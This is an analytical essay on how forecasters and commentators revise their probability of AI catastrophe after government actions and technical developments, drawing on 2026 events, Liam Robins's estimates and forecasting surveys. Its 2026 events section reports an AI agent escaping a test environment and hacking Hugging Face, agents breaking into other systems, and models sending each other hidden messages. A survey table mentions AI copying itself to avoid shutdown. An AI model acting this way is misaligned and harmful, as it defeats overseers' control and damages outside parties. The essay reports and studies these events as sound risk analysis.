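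Most policy news is weak evidence about a distant outcome, so these results suggest that people will overreact to a typical speech or summit. They might underreact to evidence as strong as a verified halt. The experimenters told participants how reliable each clue was, whereas anyone revising a p(doom) has to guess, so the comparison is not exact. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning also made smaller errors, and people who publish a p(doom) may be more like them.

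### What people disagree about

Two people can agree on every fact about an order or a repeal and still revise their probability of catastrophe by very different amounts. Disputes about how much to revise are mostly about the gap b − a and what each person already expected. The size of the gap is largely a question about alignment, because it depends on how much danger a good government response could remove. What each person expected is a matter of politics and of that person's own past beliefs.

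The calculation also depends on what counts as an adequate response. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think ordinary regulation would barely lower the probability of catastrophe, while a worldwide halt would lower it enormously, but a typical summit hardly changes the chance of a halt.

Inconsistencies in a person's estimates are easiest to find before an event. Before a vote on a bill, a person can estimate how likely it is to pass, what their p(doom) would be if it passed, and what it would be if it failed. If the average of the last two figures, weighted by the chances of passing and failing, doesn't match their current p(doom), they can correct the mistake before the vote. After the vote, few people can reliably say what they had expected.

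## Whether individuals revised for political or technical reasons

Few people write down beforehand how they would react to a summit or a repeal, so most of the evidence is what they say afterwards about why they changed their minds. These statements are hard to interpret because governments usually act on AI soon after an AI system has done something alarming. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit followed that autumn. Anyone who revised their p(doom) at the end of the year had seen both the model and the response to it, and could name either one as the reason.

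### The events of 2026

The same thing happened several times within a few months in 2026, beginning with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. By May, according to Platformer, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to about 120, while the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release.

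Ten days later the government went much further and directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 that the company had just released. Anthropic took both models offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the directive the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic complained that officials had not told it what the danger was. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process. The restrictions lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

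In July OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 22 July 2026). Anthropic also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. That month both companies backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability. Both also said they had paused some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards (Scribner, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026).

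On 8 September, Anthropic researchers, including Evan Hubinger, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by asking his colleagues to meet about the danger. Trump responded on 14 September by calling such concerns part of a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) connects the "sick conspiracy" remark to the researchers' warning. The same day, Trump told a technology conference by phone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put these fears in the same category as climate change and his own impeachments.

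Fifteen days later Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". By the end of that month Trump had also discussed AI with Xi Jinping.

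The clause about hacking closely resembles what had happened to Hugging Face, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Washington was also under pressure from the midterm elections, which were five weeks away, and from public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

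The accord is poor evidence that the president had come to take extinction seriously. He had called the idea a hoax two weeks earlier, and he presented the accord as proof that the industry could police itself. A politician who believed none of the warnings could have signed it for electoral reasons. The accord is better evidence that visible accidents can push even an unwilling government to do something, and someone who had doubted that could reasonably lower their p(doom) a little. But they would also have to weigh the accidents themselves, which showed that leading developers could not reliably contain their own agents.

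The June directive is ambiguous in a different way. It shows that officials took misuse seriously, since they were worried about what foreigners might do with the models. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would stop a model that was escaping an American company's control.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, posted on the EA Forum on 6 August, Liam Robins (2026) raised his estimate from 3.38% in June 2025 to 17.42%. Both times he used a list of eleven claims from the podcast Doom Debates. Each claim is a reason the argument for doom might fail, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" (artificial general intelligence) or "Unaligned ASI will spare us" (superintelligence). He merged two of the claims, left one without a number and gave probabilities for the remaining nine. Together these probabilities produced his inside view, which rose from about 37.5% to 42.22%.

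The headline figure rose far more, because he changed how he got from the inside view to the final estimate. In 2025 he had thought 37.5% much too high and multiplied it by three factors. He used 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) thought the risk tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem worried. In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors. He replaced the second with a weighted average, in which his own figure counted for 40% and the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for 60%:

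0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Making his changes one at a time shows how much each of them contributed.

| Step | P(doom) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimate | 3.38% | |
| Drop the factors for failed prophecies and calm insiders | 7.50% | +4.1 |
| Average with the superforecasters, at a weight of 80%, instead of multiplying by 0.2 | 8.20% | +0.7 |
| Cut their weight from 80% to 60% | 15.53% | +7.3 |
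| Use the 2026 inside view | 17.42% | +1.9 |

Robins's estimate rose by 14 percentage points, about 12 from the change of method and about 2 from changed beliefs about AI and the world. He also attributes most of the increase to the method. The exact split depends on which change is counted first. Changing only his beliefs under the old method would have raised the estimate from 3.38% to 3.80%, and the method would account for more than 13 points.

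He changed only three of the nine probabilities that make up the inside view. Let s be the probability that AGI does not arrive by 2040, m the probability that the most powerful AI is misaligned and tries to take over, and c the probability that people would catch such an AI and stop it. This formula reproduces his totals:

Inside view = (1 − s) × [0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.97 × (1 − c) × m]

The 0.2 is his probability that things end badly even if the most powerful AI is not trying to take over. The 0.97 allows for three ways catastrophe could be avoided, each of which he considered only 1% likely: that AI can't far surpass people, that it can't do physical harm, and that it would spare humanity anyway.

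In 2025 s was 15%, m was 42% and c was 20%, which gives an inside view of 37.6%. He then lowered s to 5% because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made major breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. That change alone raises the inside view to 42.0%. He also halved his probability that intelligence leads to moral goodness, from 30% to 15%, which raises m to 51% and the inside view to 46.9%. He did so because his philosophical views had shifted and because recent models had hacked databases and sent each other hidden messages while admitting that this was wrong.

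Then he raised c from 20% to 30%, which brought the inside view back down to 42.2%. This is the part of the calculation that involves governments. For years, he wrote, people in AI safety had feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal in a single jump, leaving no time to react. Instead there had been warning shots, meaning incidents that were alarming but not catastrophic, and companies and officials had responded with "a flurry of interest". He still thought developers would probably fail to stop a rogue superintelligence, but he was less sure than he had been a year before.

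This optimism lowered the inside view by 4.7 points. Since the inside view counts for 40% of the final estimate, it lowered that estimate by 1.9 points, from what would otherwise have been 19.3%. (If he had raised c before making the other changes, the reductions would have been 3.5 and 1.4 points.) Government attention can account for at most 1.9 points by this route, because he was also responding to companies' reactions and to the danger now seeming likely to grow gradually.

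The changes to m and c nearly cancel. On their own, they would have moved his inside view from 37.6% to 37.8%. After a year of rogue agents and official reactions, he had become more worried about how AI behaves and more hopeful that people would notice in time, but the total would have barely changed. He also doubled his probability that the world comes close to doom but avoids it, from 7.28% to 14.58%.

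The silence of officials also moved his estimate in the other direction, since it was part of his reason for the factor of 0.6. In 2025 he had argued that if President Trump believed AI would kill his children, he would "pull the plug". A reader who worked in government replied that he vastly overestimated what senior officials know about emerging risks, and advised him to ignore their silence entirely. By 2026 he agreed, and called his old argument "incredibly politically naive". Officials might fail to see a danger, or see it and be afraid to talk about it.

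He added that developers and officials were "silent no longer" in any case. His examples were the June restrictions, which he thought were sloppy but a sign that the administration cared about the risks, and a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Removing the factor of 0.6 added two to three points under his old method, depending on whether he removed it before or after the factor for failed prophecies. If the events of June were a substantial part of his reason for removing it, government attention may have raised his estimate by as much as it lowered it. That would not be irrational, because when officials who had seemed calm begin to act, people learn both that someone is responding and that there may be something to respond to. But he mentions the events only as a supplementary reason, and he would evidently have dropped the factor without them.

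He hardly mentions the political event that, according to critics of the Trump administration, should have raised his estimate, and he doesn't mention the repeal of Biden's order or the Action Plan. He also kept his 80% probability that an aligned superintelligence would lead to peace, although that outcome depends heavily on who controls the superintelligence. He had considered dictators and the Chinese government when he discussed that claim in 2025, and a year later he wrote that nothing he had seen since had substantially changed his mind about it.

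Robins's estimate is less precise than its decimals suggest. He calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". The superforecasters' 0.88% is also for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a different outcome from his own. If he had used their 2.4% for 2100 instead, his final figure would have been 18.3%, a change about half as large as the one produced by everything he learned about AI during the year.

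His starting point is uncertain as well. The first version of his 2025 essay gave 2.76%, which he corrected to 3.38% within two weeks. That July he moved from about 3% to 8% while recording an episode of Doom Debates. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* presents this as a large change in odds. He had heard some arguments during the conversation, but nothing had happened in the world in that time. Measured from 8%, his later rise is about nine points instead of 14.

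His revision counts as partly political under the definition, since he gave two figures and named acts of government among his reasons. But the political part is small, with some political reasons raising his estimate and others lowering it, and readers could not have identified it if he had published only the totals.

### The other cases

The table lists the people who said how and why their estimates had changed, some of whom gave no figures. It also includes one person who could not say whether his had changed.

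| Who and when | Estimate | Political reason | Technical reason | What they put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith, after 2021 | 5% to more than 10% | None | None | An inconsistency in his own figures |
| Forum participant, spring 2023 | Up, no figures | An exceptionally good response now looked unlikely | AI stalling below human level now looked unlikely | Both together |
| EA Forum respondent, end of 2023 | About 30% to about 25% | Governments took AI seriously | Language models did not seem to pursue their own goals | Political |
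| Another EA Forum reader, end of 2023 | Down, no figures | Shift in the Overton window | Advanced AI seemed closer, which limited the fall | Political |
| Alyssa Vance, start of 2024 | Down, no figures | Government agencies, among others, responded quickly | None | The response of society as a whole |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, start of 2024 | Down, no figures | The same response | Slower progress since GPT-4 | Both, as partial reasons |
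| Toby Ord, 2020 to 2025 | 10%, unsure whether it had changed | Better governance, but a worse race | AI learned from human writing | Technical |
| Gary Marcus, May to July 2025 | "Vanishingly unlikely" to about 3% | "Anti-regulatory regime" | Failures of xAI's Grok | Elon Musk's character and power |
| Robins, July 2025 | About 3% to 8% | None | None | Arguments in a debate |
| Robins, June 2025 to August 2026 | 3.38% to 17.42% | Officials reacted to incidents | Faster progress, models that hacked | A change of method |

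Political reasons are most common among the people who lowered their estimates in 2023. All four mentioned how governments or society had responded, and at least two put that reason first. Nobody in the table who raised an estimate put the American reversal of 2025 first. Marcus comes closest, because he complained about the lack of regulation, but he was mainly reacting to Musk.

This asymmetry could mean that people found the good news of 2023 more surprising than the bad news of 2025. Many had expected nothing from governments, whereas people could predict that a new president might revoke an executive order. The asymmetry could also be an accident of who reported a changed estimate. Several people blamed politics for their growing pessimism in 2025 and 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, and *Have we already lost?* includes the hostile administration among its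 five reasons for doubt. Neither reported a changed p(doom), so neither is in the table. There are so few cases that two or three more reports of a p(doom) raised for political reasons could reverse the pattern.

The largest numerical change and two of the others had little to do with political or technical events. Carlsmith revised his estimate because he noticed that his figures were inconsistent. Robins revised his first after hearing new arguments, and later because he decided he had deferred too much to other people. Most of his rise came from rethinking how much to trust superforecasters, although the dates alone might suggest that he was responding to Trump's AI policy or to Mythos.

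Some prominent people have hardly changed their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% in June 2024, after allowing for other people's views, and gave the same range in August 2026. In between, Trump won the election, the United States reversed its policy and then partly reversed it again, and an AI agent hacked a company on its own initiative. The range is wide, though, so his view could have changed considerably within it. The warnings of September 2026 also produced several new estimates, including Hubinger's, but these were first estimates rather than revisions.

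The distinction between political and technical reasons is blurred. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for optimism on the grounds that the more companies share the revenue from AI, the easier it should be for governments to mediate between them and keep any one of them from deploying a dangerous system. The hope is political, but it was prompted by a change in the market rather than by government action. The same is true of a fall in the price of chips that makes them harder to control, or a cheaper training method that puts advanced models within reach of smaller countries. Someone who cites these developments is making a judgement about governance without citing a policy event.

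The people in the table are not a random sample of those who have an opinion about AI risk. People whose estimates stay the same are less likely to write about them, because an unchanged estimate makes a less interesting essay. Most of the cases come from a few forums and blogs whose readers follow AI policy closely and are already used to putting probabilities on their beliefs.

The two people who gave exact figures and a political reason also had a personal interest in policy. The 2023 respondent was about to join the UK institute, and Robins lives in Washington and had discussed plans for a career in AI policy on the podcast. Such people may notice government action that others miss, or overestimate its effect. An engineer at an AI company might have mentioned only the models when describing the same year. The table is therefore evidence that some people revise for political reasons, but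 it can't be used to estimate how common this is.

### How to separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be itemised estimates that the same person published shortly before and after an event. Readers could then see which components changed and work out how much each contributed. Single overall figures would not be enough, because two large changes can nearly cancel out, as with c and m.

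Someone could have published a list on 11 June 2026, another after the directive of 12 June, and a third after the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The models were the same throughout, so changes between the lists would mostly have reflected what the government did. The Hugging Face incident and the September accord were about ten weeks apart. A list from late July would have captured the reaction to the incident, and one from early October the reaction to the accord, although other incidents and warnings came in between. Robins published between the incident and the accord. If he repeats the exercise with the same claims and method, the change in c will give some indication of how he judged Trump's outburst and the accord.

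His list would need to be more detailed, however. The probability that people catch and stop a misaligned AI depends on whether warning signs appear early enough, whether developers and officials pay attention to them, and whether anyone then has a method that works. A warning shot is evidence mainly about the first question, an order or an accord about the second, and a research result about the third. He raised the combined probability by ten points for reasons related to the first two, so nobody else can tell how much of the increase belongs to each unless he gives separate numbers.

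Political events with scheduled dates are easier to interpret than those that follow an accident. The date of the November 2024 election did not depend on what any AI model had just done, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, a date set by the constitution. Itemised estimates from the week before and the week after either event would have been the best available test of whether the American reversal raised anyone's p(doom). Since many people expected Trump to win, those giving estimates would also have had to say beforehand how likely they thought his victory was.

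Even good lists can mislead if people adjust the items until the total feels right. When Robins wrote his first essay, he already believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and his calculation came out in the middle of that range, which he himself noted as a reason for suspicion. One reader observed that the three multipliers largely determined the result, and that Robins might have chosen different ones if the rest of the analysis had given a different result. People can guard against this by fixing their method before an event and saying in advance which items the event should affect. For example, if a treaty on inspections is coming up for signature, they might commit to changing only their probability that governments respond adequately, and to explaining any other change separately.

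## What surveys and forecasting panels show

Unlike essays and forum posts, surveys include people whose p(doom) has not changed, so they can give a better idea of how often people revise it because of political events. But a survey can show that a policy event changed a group's estimates only if researchers ask the same people the same question shortly before and after it. Two small panels came close to this in 2023 and 2024. The larger surveys asked different people different questions, often years apart.

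### The prospect of regulation in spring 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, and eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants then spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls, and estimated the probability again.

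The skeptics' median rose only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its eleven members lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Three of those six cited the response to AI risk as their reason. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the Overton window had shifted over the previous months, "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had hardly considered in their original estimate.

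The group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, a total drop of about 51 percentage points across eleven people. The three who cited the response account for 38 of those points, and the person who halved their estimate accounts for 30. So most of the fall came from people who gave a broadly political reason, but so much of it came from one person that another eleven experts could easily have produced a different result.

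None of the three cited a government action as a reason for revising. Biden's order and the Bletchley summit were still five months away. The first reacted to public statements by scientists and executives, and the third was partly correcting an omission. By the end of May, the third also thought it somewhat likely that the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. Anyone who had already allowed for such rules had less reason to lower their estimate again in the autumn.

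The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how far these experts' estimates would have fallen if they had not spent two months talking to skeptics. Many participants said the discussions had not caused their revisions, but they may have found it easier to cite political events than to admit that the skeptics were partly right.

### Before and after the Bletchley summit

The other panel gave forecasts before and after Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the launch of the two AI safety institutes in autumn 2023. In July 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eight skeptical superforecasters how likely AI was to reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100 (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Their average answer was 0.25%. Seven of them answered again in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May.

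Five of the seven respondents gave the same probability as before. One raised it from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%.

McCaslin and colleagues think the two increases may have come either from the events of those months or from the exercise itself. In the second round, the superforecasters had to consider sixteen combinations of four alarming developments. One of the four was an AI killing more than a million people, followed by a response that did nothing to prevent a repeat. Picturing such scenarios in detail could make anyone more worried. But if government action had greatly reassured these forecasters, at least one would probably have reported a lower figure.

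The skeptics may have had little room to become less worried. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% already believes that something will prevent it, so better policy can lower that estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while an estimate of 60% can fall much further. The two panels are too small to establish a pattern, but their results fit this difference. Some of the worried experts responded to the mere prospect of regulation, while the skeptics did not become less worried even when governments acted.

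### From 2022 to 2026

Two larger projects of the Forecasting Research Institute defined AI catastrophe in the same way, as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October. Their final forecasts therefore came a few weeks after the American chip export controls and a month before ChatGPT, and provide a baseline from before nearly all the events at issue.

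The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. By then the White House had returned to testing new models, but it had not yet restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

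| Who and when | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's written summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts. Liam Robins used superforecaster medians of 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 in his own calculation. Both are slightly higher than in 2022, but they are second-hand. If they are right, the superforecasters' median for 2100 rose by about a quarter of a percentage point over four years that included ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit, the American reversal and Mythos.

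A change that small could mean that superforecasters ignored all these events, that alarming technology and encouraging policy pushed their estimates in opposite directions, or that the good political news of 2023 and the bad news of 2025 cancelled out. Two readings taken four years apart, possibly from different people, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The experts' figures are even harder to compare. At face value, the experts of 2026 were less worried about this century than those of 2022, even assuming that AI advances rapidly. But the whole difference could be due to a change in who was surveyed. The 2022 experts included think tank researchers who specialised in threats to humanity's survival, whereas LEAP also surveys economists and industry leaders, many of whom don't specialise in such threats.

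The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable because the same experts answered for both. Their median estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. If one person held both median views, they would raise their overall estimate by 0.8 percentage points for every ten percentage points of probability they moved from the slow scenario to the rapid one.

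But part of the reason is political. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first. So a forecaster who reacts to a new model may be reacting partly to what it implies about governments' ability to keep up.

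LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to powers the EU's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use models instead of whether companies may release them.

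The June directive against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. It did not count as a restriction under the question's terms, because the company had already released the models. A respondent who correctly expected dramatic government intervention within weeks could therefore still have lost points for that forecast.

### AI researchers and safety specialists

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The share who gave at least a 10% chance was nearly half in 2022 and 38% in 2023. Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 share in support of their treaty.

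The second survey had 2,778 respondents and took place in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the summit. After a year of startling new models and public warnings, the median was unchanged and the share of very worried researchers had fallen. But the second survey also included authors from more conferences, who may have been less worried all along.

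Specialists in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. They answered after the American reversal of 2025 but before the White House returned to testing models.

In a 2021 survey, 44 people who worked on the long-term effects of AI at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Depending on which question we use for comparison, safety specialists became slightly more or slightly less worried over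 the next five years.

The two 2021 questions differ from the 2026 question in time frame and in the outcomes they cover. They set no deadline, while the 2026 question covers only the period up to 2100. They also include futures in which people survive but achieve far less than they could have. The 2026 question covers disempowerment, which respondents understood in different ways. One respondent excluded any future that human preferences still strongly influence, even if it contains no people like us. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not be bad.

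Such comparisons are weak evidence, as a second survey from around the same time as the 2021 one shows. It went to several of the same organisations and covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by people misusing it. The median among its 75 respondents was 10%, although the broader question should have produced a higher probability than the 30% for unintended behaviour.

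The people who ran the two surveys discussed possible reasons for the difference between their results. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the second. MIRI's staff gave far higher estimates than anyone else. The second survey also offered a list of answers, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. No policy event between the surveys could explain a threefold difference. A change from 30% to 25% between 2021 and 2026 is therefore no evidence that safety specialists' opinions changed.

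### What forecasters expected to change their minds

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems because the same person gives a probability of catastrophe on different assumptions. The 22 participants in the 2023 project considered dozens of possible developments, nearly all by 2030. For each, they estimated how likely it was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each participant's p(doom) should be if it did not happen.

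The table gives the concerned group's medians for some of these questions. The last column compares how much a typical participant expected to learn from the answer with how much they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | P(doom) if it happens | P(doom) if not | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adopts at least five of twelve listed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.44% |
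| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 0.27% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 0.71% |
| In-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
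| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 32% | 22% | 0.41% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not fit together as one person's would. The last column was calculated for each participant before the median was taken, so it can rank events differently from the gap between the two p(doom) figures.

Some policies would greatly lower these experts' estimates. An enforced pause would reduce their median to 9%, and a package of five policies from a list by Luke Muehlhauser would reduce it to 18%. But they thought a pause very unlikely, so they did not expect to learn much from finding out whether one happened. The technical results about alignment and dangerous abilities scored higher on expected information than any of the four policies.

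The result for mandatory testing is striking because governments discussed this kind of measure in 2023. The concerned experts thought a testing requirement 80% likely, and the median expert's p(doom) would be the same with or without it. They were too confident that such a law would pass to learn much from its adoption, but apparently they did not think its absence would be informative either.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain that most participants seem to have asked themselves what kind of world would adopt a policy, so these answers do not measure how much good the policy would do. Tough American rules by 2030 could be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force politicians to act. A forecaster who believed that the rules would save lives could therefore still report no change in the probability of catastrophe.

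Technical evidence also divided the concerned experts. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, some would be more worried because dangerous AI would be closer, and others would be less worried because somebody had detected the danger in time. The group's median would be only about two percentage points higher than if evaluators found no such abilities. The skeptics were not divided in this way. Their median would be 1% if evaluators found these abilities and 0.1% otherwise. It would be 0.10% with an international body that included the United States and China, and 0.12% without one.

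Both the concerned experts and the skeptics would learn more from seeing respected people change their minds than from any of the policies. The concerned experts' median estimate would be 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their estimates by 2030, and 32% if they did not. The skeptics cared most about how other superforecasters' views would change. A summit that persuaded a few respected researchers could therefore lower many other people's estimates without those people citing the summit as a reason. Surveys that ask people for their reasons would then understate the influence of politics.

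The 2024 study of conditional forecasts also found that most policy questions would change people's estimates little. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions based on what they said would change their p(doom), and asked superforecasters and experts worried about AI to rate a selection. One question described an AI arms race by 2030, defined as either heavy government spending on AI in the United States and China, with little research collaboration and rough economic parity between them, or intense private competition without a dominant company. If this happened, the superforecasters' estimates would not change on average, and the experts' would rise by about a tenth. For superforecasters, a question about restrictions on computing power provided only 0.13% of the maximum possible information.

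Political events mattered much more to the superforecasters and experts when combined with other developments. The superforecasters' most informative question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. They put the chance at 6%, and on average they would multiply their p(doom) by 23 if it happened. The experts would multiply theirs by about four if there were high spending on AI, agreement that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety.

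These averages come from four to eight people per question, and one forecaster's extreme answer produced most of the superforecasters' result. No difference between the questions was statistically significant. Still, the answers suggest that forecasters would learn more about governments by watching them respond to a known danger than by watching whether they pass a law while the danger is still disputed. If so, the response to the rogue agents of summer 2026 is better evidence than anything governments did in 2023.

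In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and see the group's results between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they expected practical measures and sensible regulation to reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them. On that view, news about regulation should change a p(doom) somewhat but could never bring it close to zero.

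### Why small changes are hard to detect

Experts in the same Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by that date at 1% at most, even if AI progress was rapid. The main reason for the difference is probably the threshold for catastrophe. The Delphi study counted an event as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion, whereas LEAP required more than 800 million deaths.

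The form of the answer can affect estimates more than the threshold does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Professional forecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but no political revision of p(doom) comes close to that ratio.

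The time people spend on a question also affects their answers. In the 2023 project, the skeptics took about ten minutes to estimate the chance that the United States would carry out at least four of Muehlhauser's twelve policies by 2030, and their median was 15%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed question about at least five of the twelve, their median was 50%, although it should have been lower because five policies are harder to achieve than four. If thinking for longer can change careful forecasters' views this much, a researcher who finds a similar change after a summit cannot assume that the summit caused it.

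Surveys also differ in how they describe the future. When LEAP introduced its three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, a reader complained that even the "slow" one assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of LEAP's researchers replied that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree about what AI can do now may give the same conditional forecast but mean different things by it.

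Superforecasters' steadiness is also less reassuring because they have badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what has happened since. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening so soon.

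One might expect people who were this surprised by the technology to raise their estimates of its dangers. If the superforecasters' median for 2100 has hardly changed since 2022, they may have ignored evidence that should have changed it, whatever they thought of government policy. Or they may never have thought that safety depended on slow progress. Many of the skeptics in the 2023 project relied more on how hard it would be to kill everyone and on people's ability to respond to danger.

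The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, and the participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts didn't hold a distinctive view of the long-term risks.

Forecasting sites record every change, so they could show whether p(doom) fell on the day Biden signed his order. Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but a single reading doesn't show how the forecast responded to later events. Nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction, so traders in betting markets have little reason to correct a price that is too low.

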